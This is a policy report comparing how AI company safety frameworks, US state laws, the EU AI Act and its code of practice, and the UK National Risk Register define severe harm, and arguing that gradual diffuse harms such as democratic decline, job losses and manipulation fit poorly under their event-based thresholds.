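# Scoring diffuse societal harm alongside discrete catastrophe in AI risk frameworks

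## What makes a harm discrete or diffuse

An AI safety framework defines which harms from advanced AI count as severe and what has to happen before anyone uses a system that could cause them. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks since 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with a similar purpose. Most of these frameworks and laws define severe harm by deaths or money lost, often in a single incident.

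Many of the harms that people fear from AI would build up gradually. Courts and elections might work a little worse each year, voters might find it harder to tell true reports from false ones, and whole occupations might shrink. Such a harm would have no clear date, and most individuals might lose little, but the total across a country over a decade could be very large. The vocabulary for comparing these harms with an attack or an accident comes mostly from people who plan for floods, epidemics and bank failures.

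### Risk, severity and the tools for handling them

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four technical uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and each error leads to a liability claim costing $500,000 on average. In the fourth sense, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

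*Severity* is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Severity and likelihood need to be treated separately because very different situations can have the same product of the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but a rule that applies only to outcomes with more than fifty deaths would cover only the first.

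The standard vocabulary also suits events better than slow declines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts definitions in which a consequence is the "outcome of an event affecting objectives". Read strictly, this excludes any harm without an event behind it, though the same definitions count any change in a particular set of circumstances as an event, which would include a slow decline. Likelihood is still a poor fit for slow declines. One can ask how likely a flood is within five years, but for a decline already under way, the open questions are how far it will go and what is driving it. British officials compiling the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a study of 26 long-running dangers, judged the usual probabilistic assessments less effective for such risks and worked with scenarios and maps of how one risk feeds another.

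A *threshold* is the level of harm or capability at which a policy or law requires action. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites laws in California and New York that require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

A *severity scale* is finer. It is an ordered set of levels of harm, say 1 to 5, each with a description so that different outcomes can be placed on it. An *anchor* is the number or description that defines a level for one kind of harm. If the anchors for level 4 are 200 deaths and $1 billion in damage, the scale treats one death as equal to $5 million, whether or not its designers meant it to. This implied equivalence is an *exchange rate*, and any scale that covers more than one kind of harm contains some.

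A *risk register* is an official list of risks to a country or organisation, usually with scores for likelihood and impact (roughly what this report calls severity). The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the published version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials place each risk on a grid that scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, so that planners can compare risks as different as a pandemic and a power cut.

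### Four properties

A *discrete catastrophe* is severe harm from one identifiable event with a date, a place and countable victims. *Diffuse harm* builds up from many small effects across many people or years, and no single event causes it. Typical examples of the two differ in four properties.

The most obvious mark of a discrete harm is an event that can be dated. After an explosion, reporters arrive, an inquiry opens, and someone has to file an incident report. A slow loss of trust in a country's newspapers prompts none of these responses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in a user's confidence, or in willingness to consider other views, may leave nothing comparable to inspect.

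Concentration is how much each affected person loses. Damage of $5 billion shared by 50 million people costs each of them $100, which is an annoyance, but the same damage shared by 10,000 households costs each $500,000 and ruins most of them. Only the ruined households are likely to hire lawyers. In *Beyond the individual*, a study of AI and EU law, Smuha (2021) treats this as a gap in legal protection, because a person whose loss seems insignificant beside the cost of challenging it will probably not challenge it, however many others have lost the same amount.

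Speed is how quickly a harm develops. The UN's disaster-reduction office, UNDRR (2017), separates sudden-onset disasters such as earthquakes and chemical explosions from slow-onset ones such as drought and sea-level rise. A slow harm gives people time to respond, but they may also get used to it, so each year's losses look small compared with the year before.

Traceability, finally, is how confidently anyone can connect the harm to a cause. AI policy depends on the *attributable share*, the part of a measured harm that would not have occurred without a given cause, which can be very hard to determine for diffuse harm. A Bank of Korea study, reported in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found that 285,000 fewer Koreans aged 15 to 29 were in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost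 jobs, but hiring practices had also changed over those years, and the researchers could not isolate the part that AI had played. The same difficulty arises in individual cases. Li and colleagues note that if someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may contribute to the isolation, result from it, or both.

The four properties often occur together, which is why the distinction feels natural, but a harm can have some without the others. For example, a factory might leak solvent into a town's wells for twenty years before doctors link 300 deaths to the water. The harm is slow and has no specific date, but the people who died can be identified, and an engineer can trace the cause to a pipe. Epidemics are similarly mixed, since UNDRR lists epidemic disease as slow-onset and epidemics produce death tolls.

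A sudden event can also have diffuse effects or causes. A forged recording released the day before an election could decide the result. The event would take a day, but thirty years later a large part of the electorate might still not believe the official count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacted to one another in a spiral and wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes, before people stepped in and restored stability. The crash can be dated to the minute, but blame is harder to assign because the fall came from the interaction of many programs, none of which need have malfunctioned.

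When a harm has both discrete and diffuse properties, the definitions above classify it by whether a single event produced it. The poisoned wells count as diffuse harm, even though the deaths can be counted, because no single event produced them. The forged recording is harder to classify because the event is discrete but most of the damage is diffuse, so assessors have to count both the stolen election and the thirty years. Not every case should be forced into one category. Li and colleagues draw a similar contrast between catastrophic events and harmful trajectories, and say that these are ways of examining risk and can overlap. A trajectory may contain recognisable incidents, and its accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe.

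Calling a harm discrete or diffuse does not indicate how severe it is. A diffuse harm may be trivial or enormous, and being hard to see is not evidence of its size.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Several established pairs of terms sound like discrete and diffuse and mean something else.

The closest existing distinction is between *acute* and *chronic* risk. The UK government calls a risk acute if it is a discrete, time-bound event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The official examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. These categories overlap heavily with discrete and diffuse harm, but they classify sources of danger rather than the harm that results. Reliance on global supply chains,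 for example, is on the government's chronic list but may do no damage until a port closes. Chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely and more serious, as when antimicrobial resistance worsens an outbreak of disease. Putting AI on the chronic list therefore does not establish whether its harm will be discrete or diffuse.

Smuha distinguishes harms by whose interests suffer. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and illustrates three kinds with a biased facial-recognition system. If the system leads the police to treat a person of colour unfairly, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of these individual harms. *Societal harm* is damage to an interest that everyone has. In this case, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Her other examples of societal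 harm are voter manipulation, which damages democracy, and opaque decisions by public bodies, which damage the rule of law.

Societal harm in this sense is often diffuse. Smuha observes that it tends to appear later than individual harm and to come more from repeated or widespread use than from a single use. It also involves many people and organisations, from the makers of a system's components and the staff of the organisation that deploys it to a whole network of organisations doing the same thing. But diffuse harm isn't always societal. Mass unemployment, for example, could be diffuse and still be collective harm, meaning a sum of individual losses. A single event can also cause societal harm, as the forged recording does.

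If societal harm goes "over and above the sum of individual interests", as she claims, adding up personal losses will not capture it. But if all 50 million residents of a country have an interest in equal treatment, perhaps addition is still the right method, only over 50 million people instead of the few thousand whom the cameras misidentified. Tan, a researcher writing on an LSE blog in 2023, also finds the line between collective and societal harm unclear and proposes another way to draw it. She pictures society as a network in which people are dots and relationships are lines. Individual and collective harms damage dots, while societal harm damages lines, even between people whom AI has not harmed directly. This works well for polarisation, where the injury is hostility between groups. It is less clear how a broken line between two citizens would represent a court that can no longer explain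 its rulings.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risk, where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems that hold a society together "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, lost jobs and eroded rights make one another worse.

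The accumulative path starts with diffuse harm but ends in an event. Counting diffuse harm only because it can cause such an event gives it no weight of its own. The definition used here also includes diffuse harm that never leads to catastrophe. A country whose courts and elections have deteriorated is worse off even if it never collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and of a related scenario by Kulveit and colleagues. The case for measuring diffuse harm can stand whether or not that critique is correct, because it does not depend on a final collapse.

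*Systemic risk* causes the most confusion because the phrase has moved from finance into other fields. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reports that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, in a report for the G20, defined it as a risk of disruption to financial services. IADI's *Systemic Risk* gives the full definition, which adds that the disruption is caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. The Atlanta Fed's *what is systemic risk anyway* (2009) discusses an older definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, the breakdown of an entire system as opposed to its individual parts.

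Neither definition requires the breakdown to be slow. A bank run can start and end within a week. "Systemic" describes how far a failure spreads through connected institutions, while "diffuse" means that no single event caused the harm. Writers on AI often use "systemic" for both. Grey and Segerie apply it to any danger that arises from AI's integration into larger systems, then divide these dangers into decisive systemic risks, like the flash crash, and accumulative ones, like the gradual loss of reliable public information. The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" its own legal meaning.

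### Three invented cases

Abstract terms are easy to agree on until someone has to apply them, so it helps to have fixed examples.

Case A is a discrete catastrophe under any definition. An attack kills 2,000 people and does $5 billion of damage in a week. It has a date and a place, and investigators can count the dead and have a specific act to trace to the people responsible.

In case B, a democracy of 50 million people falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over ten years on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The average fall is 0.02 a year, so the decline may not look alarming in any single year. Most citizens may notice little change in their own lives, although a jailed editor or a voter turned away at the polls loses a great deal. Case B is a clear example of diffuse harm, and also of societal harm in Smuha's sense.

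In case C, 2 million workers lose their jobs over five years, and each spends one extra year out of work. No single event causes the total, so the harm is diffuse. But each dismissal can be dated, each worker can be identified, and losing a year of work is a heavy loss for that worker. Case C is therefore closer to the attack than to the democratic decline in how concentrated the harm is and how easily its victims can be counted.

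The figures in all three cases describe the whole harm. Estimating how much of it AI caused is a separate task, and would be much harder for B and C than for A.

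## What current company policies and laws count as severe

The attack in case A would count as severe under nearly every current framework and law on advanced AI, as long as the AI contributed in a way the text covers. The democratic decline in case B would count as severe almost nowhere outside the European Union. The job losses in case C are harder to classify because they may exceed the monetary thresholds but not meet other requirements in the text.

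### The definitions

Anthropic has the loosest definition. Version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced AI might cause. It gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, but no numbers. In a footnote, the company explains that it uses the words in their plain sense and addresses laws with specific thresholds in separate compliance documents.

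A worldwide version of case B could plausibly qualify, since the world would be destabilised if most democracies lost their courts and elections. But the capabilities Anthropic commits to watch for are much narrower than the definition. The policy has thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI. The threshold for new weapons comes closest to providing an anchor, because it concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The research threshold covers disruption to the global balance of power only if it is rapid.

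OpenAI works with two definitions of severe harm. Its own policy for the most serious risks, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), defines it as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

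The other definition, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), has a lower bar. OpenAI published this document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Severe harm here includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Because the definition uses the word "includes", other kinds of harm could also count as severe.

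Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers the models that Google DeepMind develops, contains no numbers. It separates "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", but its glossary defines neither term.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a different test, but amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's.

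The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition doesn't include a count of deaths or dollars. In July 2025, the European Commission published a more detailed code of practice, drafted by independent experts. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

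| Text | What counts as severe | Must one event cause it? | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The worst potential harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | No | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or thousands dead or gravely injured | No, but the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | Removed in April 2025 |
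| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses | Yes, for the numerical test | Named, but without risk tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Severe harm", undefined | No | Exploratory capability level |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Not a listed cause |
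| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Yes | Not a listed cause |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No | Not in the definition |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks of the same five types, with four specified risks that every signatory must assess | No | One of the four |

Small differences in wording can change which events count as severe, even where the numbers match. California's threshold counts deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI's version mentions only deaths. A nerve-gas release that killed 30 people and put 200 in intensive care would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy California's law.

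The thresholds also imply an exchange rate between money and casualties. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion equate each person killed or seriously injured with $20 million. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the rate in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is $100 million. On this reading, OpenAI's policy gives financial loss much less weight relative to death and serious injury than California's law does.

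### Clauses that exclude slow harm

The clearest obstacle to counting diffuse harm under California's law is its requirement that deaths or losses arise "from a single incident". Suppose an AI system acting on its own tricks a million pensioners out of $2,000 each over three years. The lost property totals $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, and theft is one of the causes the law lists. But the losses come from a million small incidents. A lawyer might argue that one continuous fraud is one incident, though that is not the natural reading.

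California's monetary test covers only property. If each of the 2 million workers in case C lost $50,000 in wages over the year, the total would be $100 billion, a hundred times the state's threshold. But future wages are not ordinarily property, so they would not count even if all the dismissals came on the same day. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the broader term "economic damage", which would naturally include lost wages, and it has no single-incident clause. Case C would fall just short of the framework's "hundreds of billions" at $50,000 a worker but would reach it at $100,000.

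For harm to count in California, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The list does not include persuading voters or replacing workers. It also excludes some sudden harm. If a chatbot helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that killed 2,000 people, the harm would not count, even though the death toll would be forty times the threshold.

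The reporting rules are also written for discrete events. Developers in California must notify the state's emergency services office of a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, generally within 15 days of discovering it. A gradual harm, such as a fall of 0.02 a year on a democracy index, has no specific date from which to count the 15 days.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 set a higher casualty threshold, at 100 people dead or seriously injured. But it had no single-incident clause, and its $1 billion damage threshold covered rights in money as well as property, so the slow theft from pensioners might well have qualified. The amended act covers smaller disasters than the original but protects less against losses that accumulate.

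OpenAI excludes slow harm in its Preparedness Framework by a different route. The company tracks a capability, meaning that it tests each major model for it and prepares safeguards, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests of the model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
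- *Severe*: the harm could reach the thresholds for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Case B does not easily meet most of these criteria, although a causal path is easy to imagine. The damage to courts and elections would depend on millions of separate uses of AI and on how judges, parties and journalists responded, so a test of one model before release could hardly track it closely. The fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is not measured in deaths or dollars, so it cannot be placed on OpenAI's scale until somebody converts it. Democracies also declined before 2021 without advanced AI, although the criterion allows for a familiar outcome that AI makes larger or cheaper.

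Slow harm can meet the last criterion because the criterion's two halves are joined by "or". A decline that takes ten years can still qualify if nobody can repair it. Case C probably fails here, since governments can pay benefits and retrain people, however imperfectly, but it is much less clear whether Case B does.

The companies already track some risks that have no direct victims. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because progress could outrun the company's ability to identify and contain new dangers. Google says automated AI research may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Anthropic's threshold for sabotage concerns acts that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Each of these risks makes other harms more likely or harder to handle. Weak courts and a badly informed electorate could have the same effect, but none of the three companies has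 a threshold for them.

The EU's definition contains none of the clauses discussed so far, but it does require a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. If an older, cheaper model could damage public debate just as badly, a company could argue that the risk is not systemic under the Act. The code of practice also lists characteristics that help identify a systemic risk. They include high speed, which favours sudden harm, but also compounding effects and difficulty of reversal, which fit a slow decline.

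### The companies' reasons, and where other harms go

OpenAI explains its high bar in the same footnote as the numbers. It wants the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it notes that its wider safety work covers many harms below that severity. This is a sensible reason to exclude small harms, since a team that has to investigate every rude answer will have less time for bioweapons. But it doesn't explain the exclusion of harms that are large and slow. The criterion about instantaneous or irremediable harm may exclude the costlier version of case C, and OpenAI doesn't justify that criterion separately, beyond noting that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria.

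Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on its "most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It says it considers other risks important too, but it leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic's policy requires it to explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. The company assesses catastrophic risks in these reports, but the policy does not restrict which benefits it may count. Many benefits of AI are diffuse, such as an hour a week saved by each of several hundred million people. Anthropic could therefore weigh small gains to very many people against possible catastrophes without weighing small losses to the same people.

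Google covers other risks under its general responsibility and safety practices, which follow its AI Principles. It argues less explicitly for a high bar for severity than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Its closest argument is that safeguards should be proportionate, matching the expected impact of a model's risk and balancing safety with innovation.

These other policies are weaker than a threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level in a tracked category until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A usage policy restricts what customers may do after release, and research on societal impacts might not change anyone's plans. If a company moves a harm out of its safety framework, many people may still work on it, but the company is no longer publicly committed to holding back a model because of it.

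### Manipulation leaves one framework and enters another

Manipulation is a useful test of all these rules because it can be sudden, like the forged election recording, or slow, like years of slightly slanted answers from a popular chatbot.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It graded persuasion by the human content a model could match. A "low" model could write content as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one could match an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI thought it could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below.

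In 2023, OpenAI worried partly about cost. Strong persuasion had been rare because it took so much human effort, but a model could generate anything up to its own level for almost nothing. Diffuse harm might arise from this kind of cheap persuasion in great volume, yet the old rule would have allowed a lot of it. A model rated medium could be released, and OpenAI compared that level to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics or marketing.

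In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the revised framework, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges around persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its support for state bills on labelling the origin of AI content and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for such labels. It concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion, but didn't specify which criteria.

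Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the change in its headline as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. Critics responded that this kind of harm may be irreversible. If they are right, persuasion can meet the fifth criterion even if it works slowly. A court can, at least in principle, order a new election, but it is harder to say what would help an electorate that has stopped believing official results, because any remedy would have to persuade people who no longer listen.

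OpenAI's measurability criterion gives it a stronger defence. Researchers can run experiments on how far a chatbot shifts opinions, but the effect on a country also depends on who hears the message, how often they hear it and what everyone else is telling them. That effect is hard to test before release. This is a reason to monitor the model in use, but it does not change how bad the harm could be.

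Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, in September 2025, when it announced a third version of its framework that added harmful manipulation as a risk domain (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). In the current text, a model reaches the critical level for this domain if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

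For each dangerous capability, Google recommends a level of security to stop outsiders from stealing or altering the model. For manipulation, it cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against security measures that would seriously slow innovation. Even so, it recommends the same level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

This reasoning is open to question because society can defend itself only if somebody notices the harm, which may not happen until several elections have passed. Google has also introduced a lower tier for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, but that tier does not include manipulation. A model that did moderate damage to public debate in many countries would therefore fall below the only level Google has set for manipulation.

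### The dispute over the EU code

While OpenAI was removing persuasion, experts working on the EU code were deciding whether companies should have to assess it. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale discrimination, and persuasion and manipulation. Its description of manipulation mentioned loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge, both diffuse harms.

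The drafters then removed automated research from the compulsory list. Later, in the third draft, from March 2025, they moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights and society to a separate list that companies could choose to consider, but kept manipulation compulsory.

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The group included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act. They argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed, and that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process the same month, complaining that the code did nothing for people's access to reliable information. Large technology companies,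 by contrast, argued that the drafts already required more than the Act did.

The disagreement was partly about which half of the legal definition to emphasize. The lawmakers could cite its express mention of fundamental rights and society as a whole. A defender of the shorter list could reply that the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most capable models, and that even a crude hiring algorithm from 2015 can discriminate. This reply is stronger for discrimination than for manipulation, where a more capable model is plausibly more dangerous.

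The final code split the difference. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also go through a structured process to identify other systemic risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. The examples in the code's appendix include risks to democratic processes and economic security, and from the concentration of power. A signatory therefore has to think about something like case B, but it may decide that its own model poses no systemic risk of that kind. (The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate.)

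Requiring companies to assess the risk of manipulation has not yet produced much of a way to measure it. OpenAI's 2026 governance document names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it sets out three tiers of capability with examples, but for manipulation it has only a short paragraph and no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It does have tiers for loss of control, although some of those are exploratory too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for manipulating the public, and Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate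 documents.

The definitions of manipulation differ on whether a change in beliefs alone counts, which matters for slow harm. The EU code covers the strategic distortion of "behaviour or beliefs". OpenAI's definition refers to the strategic distortion of behaviour, but its examples include coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Google's critical level requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour. If a long propaganda campaign gradually persuaded voters to distrust the official count, but they still turned out at every election, their beliefs would have changed without a change in behaviour. The EU's wording would cover this case and OpenAI's probably would too, but on a literal reading Google's would not.

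All three definitions also centre on deliberate influence or misuse. The EU code and OpenAI both refer to "strategic" distortion, and Google's domain covers misuse of a model's manipulative abilities. But people could lose the habit of checking claims because a chatbot is convenient, or a local newspaper could close because its readers now get summaries from an AI system, without anyone being manipulated. A company that signed the EU code could still identify such a harm as a risk to society as a whole, but it would have to add the harm to the list itself.

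## How national risk registers score political and social damage

Companies that sign the EU code must assess harmful manipulation without any agreed way to measure it. National emergency planners have worked on a similar problem for longer. A terrorist attack or a failed power grid can frighten people, keep them from work and damage their trust in the government, and several governments score these effects on severity scales alongside deaths and financial losses. But these scales are for events, and the UK has taken most slow-moving risks off its scale.

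### The British scale

The UK government says the 2026 edition of its register contains 87 single risks and eight scenarios that link several risks. For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, for example, up to half the population develops symptoms. This shared standard makes comparison fairer, because otherwise one department might describe a mild flood and another the worst cyberattack it could imagine.

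Officials then assess the harm on seven dimensions, which the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes in some detail:

- *Human welfare*: deaths, injuries, illness (including mental illness), evacuation and shelter.
- *Behavioural impact*: changes in how people behave, and public outrage.
- *Essential services*: disruption to transport, health care, schools, banks, food, water, energy and government services.
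- *Economic damage*: financial cost, including working hours lost.
- *Environmental impact*: damage to the environment.
- *Security*: effects on the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice system.
- *International impact*: damage to foreign relations, development and international law, and the displacement of people.

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The 2025 register gives anchors for deaths, casualties and economic cost. The casualty anchors are about twice as high as those for deaths.

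| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

These anchors imply an exchange rate between deaths and money that changes along the scale. From one level to the next, deaths rise about fivefold while the cost rises tenfold. At the bottom of level 1, one death scores the same as £1 million. At the bottom of level 5, about 1,000 deaths score the same as £10 billion, or £10 million each. Relative to a death, a pound therefore counts about a tenth as much in a catastrophe as in a small accident. Officials don't explain this in the register, and it may result from their choice of round numbers.

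The register does not explain what each score for outrage means. An internal guide to the assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, is slightly more detailed. It lists two behavioural indicators, "public perception" and "public outrage", each scored from 0 to 5. The guide still covers chronic risks, so it appears to date from before 2022, and the current indicators may differ.

Emergency planners need to know whether crowds will gather or people will ignore instructions, so it makes sense for them to score outrage. But outrage is a poor measure of damage to a democracy. Citizens may be furious about a lawful and necessary tax, yet hardly notice when a government replaces independent judges one by one. If people get used to each year's losses, the democratic decline in case B could do severe damage and still score close to zero for outrage.

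None of the seven dimensions covers democratic institutions as such, although parts of case B would fit under security (the courts) or essential services (the civil service). The 2026 edition comes closer by adding entries for serious disruption to the criminal justice system and for interference in democracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* quotes the possible forms of interference. Most are acts that could be given a date, such as an attack on election infrastructure or the leak of a party's private documents, but the list also includes "deterioration of the online information space", which is gradual.

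### Turning seven scores into one

The government combines the seven scores into a single impact score, but the 2025 register doesn't give the formula. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which suggests a method close to taking the highest score. This matters a great deal for political harm. A scenario that scores 5 for security and 0 for everything else has a highest score of 5 but an average of only 0.7.

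Two entries suggest that harms other than deaths affect the scores. The 2025 register puts the assassination of a high-profile figure at level 2. If the scenario has one victim, the death alone would justify only level 1, so the higher score presumably reflects public shock, the burden on the police or some other effect. Officials raised the loss of drinking water from level 1 in the 2025 edition to level 5 in 2026 because new analysis found far larger effects on essential services than they had expected. An equivalent change on the scale for deaths would be from a handful of victims to more than a thousand.

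When the seven scores are combined into one, however, readers tend to misread the result as a measure of deaths and money. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, explains the "moderate" rating of a cyberattack on data centres as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures are the anchors for level 3, but an attack could reach that level by disrupting services without killing anyone.

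The printed anchors are enough to score two of the invented cases. The attack in case A scores 5 for its 2,000 deaths and 4 for its $5 billion of damage. The job losses in case C also score 5 if they cost $100 billion in wages (roughly £75 billion), because the British method, unlike California's law, explicitly counts lost working hours. Judged by its highest score, case C would then be as severe as case A, but it would probably not appear in the register because 2 million dismissals spread over five years are not an emergency.

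### Where the slow risks went

The UK used to score slow, or "chronic", risks on the same scale as floods and explosions. The internal guide gives modern slavery and child sexual abuse as examples. Departments had to describe the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period before scoring it.

The 2020 register was the last to include chronic risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials dropped them from the internal assessment of 2022, and the public register followed. They did so partly because the register is for people who prepare emergency responses, while governments deal with chronic risks mainly by changing policy. A fire service can rehearse for a wildfire, for example, but not for an ageing population. Officials also dropped them because they had doubts about probabilistic assessment.

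In July 2025, the government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* to replace the old entries. For each risk, the published assessments describe current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible remedies, short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties, and map its links to other risks. They contain no scores for likelihood or impact.

The closest thing to a score is the number of links each risk has. Each link, drawn as an arrow on the map, shows that one risk affects another risk or a vulnerability, such as a group of people, and whether the effect is harmful or helpful. The weakening of international institutions has the largest number of direct effects on other risks. Threats from hostile states have the most links in total, including links to 11 acute risks. The dominance of a few global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Officials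 therefore conclude that it needs its own measures, because work on other risks will do little to reduce it.

Counting the arrows helps in deciding where to intervene, but it doesn't measure severity. An arrow from AI to fraud counts the same as an arrow from AI to biological weapons. The totals also depend on how officials divide up the subject. If they had treated fraud and organised crime as one risk, every risk that affects both would have one fewer arrow.

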